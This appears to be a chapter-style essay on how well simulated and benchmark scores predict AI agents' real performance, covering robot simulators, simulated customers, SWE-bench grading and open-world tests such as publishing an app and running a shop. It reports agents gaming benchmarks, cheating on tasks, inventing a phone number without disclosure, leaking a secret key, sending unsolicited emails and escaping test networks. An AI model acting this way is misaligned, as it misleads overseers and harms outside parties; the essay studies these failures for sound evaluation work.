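Kadian and colleagues, at Facebook and Georgia Tech, made an early comparison of this kind. A small wheeled robot had to drive to a given point in a room containing cardboard obstacles. The researchers scanned the room in three arrangements and loaded the scans into the Habitat simulator. They then ran nine navigation agents in both the simulator and the room, three times on each of five routes per arrangement. The 405 real runs took about 40 hours.

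The first simulator settings were much like those of a public competition held in 2019. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. Almost all the agents succeeded nearly every time in the simulator, so their simulated scores barely differed, while their real success rates varied widely. The correlation was 0.603 for the competition's main score, which also rewarded short routes, but the simulator still put 9 of the 36 pairs of agents in the wrong order.

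Much of the trouble came from collisions. A simulated robot that drove into a wall at an angle slid along it, as characters do in many video games, whereas the real robot's bumper made it stop. Agents trained with reinforcement learning had learned to exploit this flaw by sliding along obstacles to shorten their routes. The simulator also measured each step as a straight line, even when the line went through a wall, so some routes were recorded as shorter than the shortest possible one.

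The researchers turned sliding off and tested the same nine agents again without retraining them. The correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.844 for success and from 0.603 to 0.875 for the score that rewarded short routes. The number of wrongly ordered pairs fell from nine to five.

These later figures are probably a little too high. The researchers tried 22 combinations of settings, with sliding on or off and eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements, and kept the one with the highest correlation. They would have needed to test that combination on new agents to be sure it would predict as well for them. Still, the improvement has a clear physical explanation, so luck is unlikely to account for most of it. The best setting for random error was zero, although no real robot moves perfectly. Kadian and colleagues suspect that their model of the error was inaccurate. If so, leaving the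 error out gave better predictions than simulating it inaccurately.

### A robot arm and its digital copy

Researchers now do most of this work with robot arms. *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) provides a simulated copy of a cheap 3D-printed arm and its surroundings. The arm has to follow instructions such as "place the spool between the whistle and the tape". Four of the five policies Hickok compared are networks that turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. The fifth is a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, that writes code to control the arm and uses one of those networks, Galaxea 0.5, for grasping.

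None of the five had trained on real data from this arm's set-up. Each attempted the same 45 arrangements of objects once in simulation and once on the real table:

| Policy | Simulated success | Real success | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 84% | 64% | 20 |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 67% | 53% | 13 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 56% | 24% | 31 |
| π0.5 | 49% | 18% | 31 |
| MolmoAct2 | 24% | 16% | 9 |

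This result is the opposite of the one in the invented example. The simulated average is far too high, at 56% compared with 35% in reality, but the simulated ranking matches the real one exactly, with an MMRV of zero. Pearson's r is 0.90.

Subtracting the average difference of 21 points from the simulated scores does not accurately predict real success rates. It predicts about 4% for MolmoAct2, which achieved 16%, and about 35% for GR00T, which achieved 24%. The differences vary because the simulator's errors affect some policies more than others. For example, the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so a clumsy policy could knock it out of place. Hickok recommends trusting the comparisons between policies and treating the simulated success rates as upper limits.

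Even the ranking is less certain than it looks. GPT-6.1 Sol beat Galaxea 0.5 on the real table by 29 successes to 24, but that lead could easily be due to chance, and the two policies are not independent because one uses the other to grasp. The 95% interval for Pearson's r is 0.66 to 0.97, but it accounts only for chance variation in the episodes, with the same five policies each time. Treating the five as a sample of the policies someone might want to test widens the interval to about 0.09 to 0.99, using the standard approximation.

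A simulator can also predict well for one kind of change and badly for another. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares five policies in three simulators and on a real arm, using 11,800 simulated attempts and 1,115 real ones. When the researchers reworded the instructions, the simulator VLA-Arena ranked the policies in the same order as the real tests. When they changed the lighting or blurred the picture, its ranking had a Spearman correlation of zero with the real one. The best of the three simulators, REALM, averaged a correlation of 0.70 over four kinds of change. With only five policies, small differences between these figures mean little, since swapping two neighbours in a perfect ranking already lowers the correlation to 0.9.

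Whether a simulated score predicts real performance may also depend on what the evaluator measures. *MANIGUARD* (2026) compared three robot policies in four matched settings. The correlation between simulation and reality was 0.91 for task success but only 0.09 for how often a policy broke a safety rule. The same kinds of unsafe behaviour appeared in both, such as knocking over an object before opening a drawer, but at unrelated rates. Validating that simulator on task success would therefore give no good reason to trust its estimates of the rate of safety violations.

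### Simulated customers

Office work should be easier to simulate than physical work in one respect, because a copy of a shop's order system can behave exactly like the original. The people are much harder to copy. In customer-service tests such as τ-Bench, a language model plays the customer and is given instructions about what the customer wants.

*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) describes an experiment by Seshadri and colleagues that used τ-Bench's retail tasks to compare such simulated customers with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. An agent's success rate changed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. Compared with real people, simulated customers made agents look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. These errors can partly cancel in an average, which is another way an average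 can be right even when the comparisons behind it are wrong.

The simulated customers also asked more questions and were more polite than real people. An agent that relies on customers to volunteer information clearly and patiently may therefore do better in the test than with real customers.

The simulation predicted agents' performance less accurately for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of Standard American English. Agents also succeeded less often with the first group. The results were similar for speakers of Indian English. A company whose customers differ from the people its simulator imitates would need to check the results for each group separately.

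Training in Surge AI's simulated shop, Corecraft, raised a model's score on a later version of the retail test by 7.4 points. This is a fair comparison if the same simulated customer took part before and after training. But the gain is smaller than the 9-point difference that changing the customer made in Seshadri's experiment, so it is weak evidence of how much better the model would serve real people.

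### Code that passes its tests

For programming agents, the least reliable part of a benchmark is often the grader. SWE-bench gives an agent a real problem report from an open-source project and uses automatic tests to check whether its code fixes the problem. The people who run the project hold code to a higher standard because they will have to maintain it.

In 2026 METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked maintainers of several of these projects to review agents' solutions as they would any proposed change. After METR adjusted for the fact that maintainers disagree and sometimes reject good human work, it found that they would have rejected about half of the solutions that had passed the tests. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and had no chance to revise their code after a review, as a human contributor normally would. The result is therefore better evidence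 of what a passing score meant than of what the agents could have achieved with feedback.

If maintainers rejected the same share of every agent's passing solutions, the benchmark would still rank the agents correctly. If that share were half, for example, an agent that scored 60% would have solutions accepted on 30% of the tasks. The ranking would be unreliable if some agents wrote tidy code and others wrote code that did little more than satisfy the tests. To check, an evaluator would have to rank the agents by the maintainers' acceptance rate and compare that ranking with the benchmark's, as in the robot studies.

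### From the task to the score

A score can be wrong because of a fault in the task, the simulated user or the grader. Caban cites a review of ten agent benchmarks in which seven had faulty tasks and seven had faulty grading. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of one set of airline-booking tasks.

He proposes multiplying the validity of the three stages to get an upper limit on the validity of the whole. If the tasks preserve 70% of what the evaluator wants to measure, the simulated users 80% and the grader 75%, the score preserves at most 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 42%. He presents this as a rough guide, not a theorem, which seems right because nobody has a good way to measure the three percentages on the same scale, and he could not estimate the grader's share for any of the benchmark set-ups he examined. The multiplication is still a useful warning against checking only the easiest stage, since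 human judges may agree perfectly about conversations in which the customer was unrealistic.

An agent can also make its score less predictive by finding a way to earn it without the ability being tested. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, audited 2,385 records of agents' attempts at 15 benchmarks. They checked each record for information or control that the task should not have provided, evidence that the agent used it, and credit for the result. A score counts as inflated only when all three are present, so opening an answer file without using it does not count.

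In one task, the agent had to produce an efficient sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts numbers in order. The agent showed no sign of having searched for a solution itself. It submitted the best known answer, which was public, and got full marks. Submitting a known answer would be sensible in a job where somebody just needs the network. The full marks are misleading only because the score was supposed to measure whether the agent could discover one.

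The audit measures the damage as

G = S_exploit − S_intended

where S_exploit is the score with the shortcut and S_intended is the score on the same task without it. In the cases where the researchers could make this comparison, G was between 0.45 and 1.00, mostly or entirely explaining the score. But they could calculate it only where a comparison score existed, so these figures are not an estimate of how much a typical benchmark score is inflated. A language model also made the initial judgements, although the researchers checked its evidence against the records.

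### What a good correlation licenses

A good correlation between simulated and real scores justifies using the simulator to choose between agents like those in the comparison, on similar tasks and by the same measure. A developer with thirty versions of an agent could test them all in simulation and then run the expensive real trials on only the best few. But a good correlation does not justify quoting the simulated success rate as the real one. Likewise, if an agent passes n simulated levels without a failure, the 3/n bound applies only to its simulated failure rate. An evaluator who needs the real rate should also check whether the two scores are close.

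The real-world trials were also run under particular conditions. On Hickok's table, the arm stood still and the clock stopped while the language model was processing. A typical attempt took GPT-6.1 Sol 197 seconds in total, compared with 38 for Galaxea 0.5. The simulator predicted which policy would do better under those conditions, but the order might be different on a moving production line.

A correlation measured on older policies may also not hold for newer ones. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that SIMPLER, an earlier simulator, first showed that simulation could evaluate real manipulation policies, but that its scores do not correlate well with the real performance of recent general-purpose policies. In the 2026 comparison of three simulators, SIMPLER's average rank correlation was 0.40. The robots and tasks had changed as well as the policies, so it is hard to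 say how much of the decline was due to the newer policies. *PolaRiS* reports an average Pearson correlation of 0.9 for its own simulator, which is built from video scans of real rooms, but that figure too covers only the policies tested.

Simulated scores are likely to be less reliable for later agents, because once a simulator has a good reputation, developers train in it and keep the versions that score highest. Both steps favour any agent that has found a flaw in the simulator, as Habitat's agents did when they found that they could slide. Suppose a sixth policy joined Hickok's five and used some quirk of the simulated physics to reach 95% in simulation, but managed only 20% on the real table. Pearson's r would fall from 0.90 to about 0.48, and the policy with the highest simulated score would be one of the worst on the real table.

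*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) trained walking policies inside neural networks that had learned to predict a robot's movements, then tested the policies in a conventional physics simulator rather than on a physical robot. Policies from three of the networks that the researchers had rebuilt themselves earned predicted returns of 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79, while a policy from the original network earned 2.07. In the physics simulator, the three policies with higher predicted returns fell over in every episode, while the policy from the original network fell over in 10% of episodes.

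An evaluator should therefore repeat the paired runs as new agents arrive, starting with those that have the highest simulated scores. Watching how these agents get their scores also helps, because it can reveal faults in the simulator without tests on a real robot. For example, a simulated robot might reach its goal by a route shorter than any that is physically possible.

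## Evaluating agents on open-ended tasks in the real world

Hickok could test every robot policy on the same 45 arrangements of objects because objects on a table can be put back where they started. An evaluator can't reset customers or app reviewers, who remember what happened last time. To find out how an agent deals with them, someone has to give it the real job, usually once or a few times, and then study closely what it did.

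### From single questions to real jobs

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, call such a test an open-world evaluation and place it at the far end of a gradient with five levels:

1. Single questions with known answers.
2. Open-ended chat.
3. Agent benchmarks that record only whether the agent succeeded, such as SWE-bench.
4. Agent benchmarks whose evaluators also read the logs, the record of what the agent saw, wrote and did.
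5. Open-world evaluations.

Each level takes more work than the one before, and evaluators move along the gradient as agents approach full marks on the easier tests. The levels shade into one another, so Kapoor and colleagues classify a test by five dimensions:

- *Openness:* whether the agent works among live users and services or in a closed copy, called a sandbox.
- *Complexity and duration:* whether the task would take a person days or weeks, or only minutes or hours.
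- *Number of tasks:* whether there are few enough for someone to inspect each one closely.
- *Human intervention:* whether people may help with obstacles that have nothing to do with the ability under test.
- *Method of evaluation:* whether the verdict rests mainly on reading the logs or on a single overall score.

Three recent tests use quite different tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from the XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, consists of long office and personal tasks on a computer with copies of real websites. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses freelance projects that clients had already paid a professional to do. In their first experiment, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to publish an app in Apple's App Store.

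| | OSWorld 2.0 | Remote Labor Index | App Store experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Copies of 31 websites | Real commissions, but no live client | Apple's real store and reviewers |
| Duration | Median of 1.6 hours for a person | Average of 29 hours for a person | Ten days, mostly waiting for Apple |
| Number of tasks | 108 | 240 | 1 |
| Human intervention | None; a language model plays the user | None | Allowed for incidental obstacles |
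| Method | Automatic checks of the result | People compare the work with a professional's | Publication, plus a reading of the logs |

No single dimension decides whether an evaluation counts as open-world. Anthropic's livestream of Claude playing *Pokémon Red* counts, even though the game is a sandbox, because it was one run lasting weeks and people judged it by watching. The agent spent about 80 hours stuck in one place. Kapoor and colleagues don't count Anthropic's use of agents to find security holes in the Firefox browser, even though it took place in a real setting, because its main purpose was to fix the browser.

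### Nearly finished work in OSWorld 2.0

In one OSWorld 2.0 task, the agent has to claim travel expenses through an old-fashioned company website. The rules are in a PDF, the amounts are in receipts and bank records, and the employee's details are in an earlier claim. While the agent works, an email arrives that changes what it should do. The agent also has to ask the user about an inconsistency that only the user can clear up.

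The task has several features that most games lack, including incomplete instructions and records that contradict each other. But some of these features are rare in the benchmark as a whole. Only 10 of the 108 tasks change while the agent works, and only 6 test whether it asks the user when it should.

Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average, which the benchmark compares with the final state of the computer. If sᵢ is the share of the credit that an agent earns on task i, and there are N tasks, *RSIAgent* (2026) gives the two overall scores as:

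Partial = 100 × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

Binary = 100 × (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) / N

An agent that always passed 26 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints would have a partial score of 96 and a binary score of zero. Real agents also show a wide gap. The first three rows below come from *OSWorld 2.0*, and the last comes from a later leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0*:

| Model | Tasks completed in full | Partial score |
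|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | 77.7% |

Opus 4.8 earned 54.8% of the credit but finished only 20.6% of the tasks, so it must have averaged about 43% of the credit on the tasks it did not finish ((54.8 − 20.6) / 79.4 ≈ 0.43). Partial credit and completion rate can also rank agents differently. GPT-5.5 earned slightly more partial credit than Opus 4.7 but finished clearly fewer tasks.

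Which score matters depends on who sees the work next. Partial progress may save an experienced colleague time if she will check the claim and correct it. But if the agent submits the claim by itself, one wrong amount can make the 26 correct checkpoints worthless.

Opus 5's row calls for some caution because a second row for the same model at the same settings gives 31.4% and 68.3%, and Snorkel AI does not explain the difference. The higher completion rate does not match any whole number of tasks out of 108, but it matches 43 out of 97, so the two rows may cover different sets of tasks. *RSIAgent* uses only 82 of the tasks and counts one as a failure because the task's set-up broke. Choices like these can easily change a score by a point or more, so a reader should check how many tasks a percentage covers.

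In the logs, agents failed because they forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived halfway through, guessed instead of asking the user and left out the final checks. They seldom failed because they couldn't operate the software. Short tasks rarely expose these weaknesses. Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% on a version of the original OSWorld, whose tasks take a person about two minutes.

### Work that somebody paid for

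Trained annotators devised about 90% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks. The Remote Labor Index instead uses 240 past projects from 23 freelance fields. Clients had paid more than $140,000 in total for these projects, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. One client wanted a new version of her engagement ring with a different stone. Another supplied a recorded voiceover and wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company.

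Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5% when the test launched in October 2025. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026. On the leaderboard of 10 November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026). The next best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached 21.3%.

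The rise reflects improvements to the harness as well as better models. For the July results, the evaluators gave agents more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project, and added a second agent that criticised the first one's work as a demanding client might. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, compared with the usual $50, because its output costs more. These are reasonable ways to find out what an agent can do, but a buyer with a simpler set-up should expect weaker results.

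In OSWorld 2.0, the models tested at its launch did worse on longer tasks and finished none that would take a person more than 163 minutes. In the Remote Labor Index, success did not fall on jobs that took people longer. Agents failed at some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but finished some coding jobs in minutes that would take a person a long time. The time a job takes a person is therefore an unreliable guide to whether an agent can do it, at least across very different kinds of work.

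An agent's results also depend on how fully its task is described. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* reports that in an early round of GDPval, OpenAI's test built from professional tasks, human raters preferred the leading model's work to a professional's in 47% of cases. At about the same time, the best agent scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. Windfall Trust points out that GDPval describes each task in detail, whereas freelance clients often leave things out. The two tests also cover different kinds of work, so their instructions may not explain the whole difference.

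Neither test includes everything a professional does. The agent gets a brief and a set of files, and never has to phone the client or work out over several months what she really wants. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on such tests to go along with real usefulness, but argue that even high scores would not show that agents could take over whole professions.

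Human judging is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried replacing it with an automated judge. They adjusted the judge until it agreed with people about earlier models, then applied it to two new ones. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people had passed 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people had passed 8.3%. The judge ranked the models well, with a Spearman correlation of 0.90, but inflated their success rates, as many robot simulators do.

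In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, supposedly a view of its 3D model. It had made the picture with an image generator, and the model itself was misshapen. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D file and look around, which requires the same computer skills that the agents lack.

### Why benchmarks can be too high or too low

Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks tend to overstate ability because developers can train an agent on any task precise enough to grade automatically. This training can raise the score without giving the agent the broader ability. Answers from well-known tests also leak into training data, and sandboxes leave out many of the complications of real work.

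Benchmarks can also understate what an agent can do. An agent that could do the job may fail because it runs into a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out programs, and the benchmark counts this as an ordinary failure. With hundreds of tasks to run, evaluators can't step in to help on each one or spend thousands of dollars per attempt, although some of the most impressive results have cost that much.

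Reading an agent's logs can show that its benchmark score is too high or too low. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) cite agents that found a benchmark's answers online, and others that fixed a bug by looking up a later version of the same code. In the airline tasks of τ-Bench, the customer-service test, they found that faulty and ambiguous tasks had understated by nearly 50% how often agents succeeded in all five attempts.

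The logs also matter for safety, because agents with the same score can behave very differently. A coding agent that fails because of a typing error and one that fails by deleting a whole branch of the code both get zero. In OSWorld 2.0, an agent put a project online as instructed but also published a secret key stored in one of its files. The agent would have passed a check that only tested whether the project was online.

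### Publishing an app

Kapoor and colleagues chose a simple app because they were less interested in programming than in the rest of the work: security certificates, screenshots, a privacy policy, compliance questionnaires and Apple's review. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a virtual Mac, accounts with Apple, GitHub and Gmail, and a harness called OpenClaw. They told the agent that it was under evaluation and that avoidable requests for human help would count against it.

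The agent wrote an app for breathing exercises, published a privacy policy, completed Apple's forms and submitted the app, all in about 45 minutes. Apple approved it ten days later.

The run cost about $1,000, of which development and submission took only $25. Almost all the rest went on checking whether Apple had reached a decision. The evaluators had scheduled these checks every five minutes instead of OpenClaw's usual thirty, so the total is a poor estimate of what publishing an app has to cost. Partway through, without being told to, the agent began delegating the checks to helper agents and keeping shorter notes, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3.

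People intervened five times. Four interventions were due to Apple's rules, the evaluators' requirement that they approve the release, or a crash in OpenClaw. Only one was avoidable, and it happened because the agent lost track of login details it had received earlier. When a team member suggested using them again, the agent searched its files, found a different key that also worked, and continued.

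The evaluators found a more worrying failure only when they read the logs. The agent had invented a phone number for Apple's form without telling anyone, and Apple approved the app. The agent could have asked for a number, since it had asked for help with the login details. Kapoor and colleagues suspect that their own instructions contributed, because an agent that loses marks for requesting help has a reason to avoid it.

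Apple also approved a sound switch that did nothing and screenshots with obvious formatting errors, so acceptance is weak evidence of quality. The reviewers raised no objections, so the agent never had to answer a critical reviewer or revise a rejected app. The experiment is good evidence that an agent could get a simple app into the store in early 2026 with very little help. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about the result four weeks before publishing it, because someone could use the same method to submit spam on a large scale.

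### A shop with real customers

Project Vend tested an agent on people who had their own aims. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had a version of Claude nicknamed Claudius run an office shop, where employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. According to Kapoor and colleagues' survey of such projects, Claudius managed stock, prices and customers for several weeks and lost a substantial amount of money through poor planning, factual errors and excessive discounts.

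In the second phase, newer models ran shops in several places and made a weekly profit. Anthropic also let *Wall Street Journal* staff try to trick the agent, and they persuaded it to give away stock. These results show that such an agent could run a small shop for mostly ordinary customers, but a few customers determined to trick it could still ruin the business.

For the third phase, Andon Labs took a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and assigned another Claude-based agent, Luna, to run it at a profit. Luna's work includes hiring staff and designing the brand. By the six-question inventory, this test is about as different from CoinRun as a test can be, partly because a poor decision about staff can leave someone without an income.

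### How to run an open-world evaluation

Kapoor and colleagues make six recommendations, which fit naturally into the order in which an evaluator would need them:

1. *Name the ability.* Decide before the run what success would show. When agents built a C compiler, a program that turns code into something a computer can run, admirers compared it with what earlier agents could do and critics compared it with professional compilers. Both had a point, because nobody had made clear which comparison the experiment was meant to test.
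2. *Do dry runs.* These catch faults in the harness that would otherwise look like failures of the agent. The two dry runs for the app stopped before submission, so as not to waste Apple's time.
3. *Monitor the agent live.* In AI Village, a long-running project in which several agents pursue goals together, agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. A second agent can watch for such actions and alert a person.
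4. *Record every intervention.* Write down when somebody helped, why and how, including the doubtful cases.
5. *Read the logs and release them.* Outsiders can then check the evaluators' conclusions and look for things they missed.
6. *Report the cost.* Include the preparation, which for the app took about eight hours of people's time and another $50 of computing.

It helps to decide what to look for before reading the logs. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of searching for deleted databases. Such cases are rare and easy to confirm, so the search should be broad enough to miss as few as possible, even if it raises false alarms. Estimating how often agents cheat is harder, because false alarms and missed cases both distort the estimate. Logs can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, so even a careful search may overlook something important.

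Evaluations in real settings also need safeguards. For the app, the evaluators kept the agent in a virtual machine, checked on it daily and required a person's approval before release. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents under test had broken into other organisations' systems from improperly sealed test networks, so evaluators should limit which outside systems an agent can reach.

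### How much one run can prove

Most open-world evaluations have a sample of one, which is the obvious objection to them. By the reasoning behind the 3/n bound, one success is compatible with a success rate as low as 5%, and one failure with a rate as high as 95%.

How useful a single success is as evidence depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Apple needed to know whether agents could get apps through its review at all. A spammer who submits a thousand apps at a success rate of 5% will publish about fifty, so even one success is a useful warning. A company that wants an agent to publish its app on a fixed date needs to know how often the agent fails, and one success provides little evidence of that.

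An unreliable agent can look much like a reliable one if it gets repeated attempts and the report describes only a successful one. An agent that succeeds 10% of the time has an 88% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts, since 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88. Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend reporting success rates for a given budget or number of attempts where possible.

Running each agent once is also a poor way to choose between them. If one agent succeeds 70% of the time and another 50%, a single trial of each will give the same result half the time, and 15% of the time only the weaker agent will succeed. Kapoor and colleagues accept that their method can't rank agents cleanly. A benchmark is better for shortlisting agents, and an open-world evaluation can then show how the chosen agent behaves on the job.

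Comparing agents over time is also difficult because the internet keeps changing. An agent that publishes an app next year may succeed because it is more capable than an earlier agent or because it found a description of how the earlier one did it. Releasing the logs makes this worse, since they contain a worked solution. The evaluator can ask for a different app, but then the two runs don't test quite the same thing. I would still publish the logs, because letting others check the result matters more than keeping the test easy to repeat.

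The hardest thing to settle is how much credit an agent deserves, because human help can determine whether it succeeds. In one experiment from the survey, two coding agents tried to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. Working alone, both failed and submitted solutions that cheated. Claude Code, one of the two, succeeded with human guidance. Leaving that guidance out of a report would make it seem that Claude Code had succeeded alone.

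Careful records solve part of this problem, but the right way to count interventions depends on how the reader plans to use the agent. Kapoor and colleagues reasonably excluded Apple's security prompts from their count of the agent's failures, since Apple requires a person to approve them. A company planning to leave the same agent running overnight should count them, because the work will stop at the first prompt until someone approves it.
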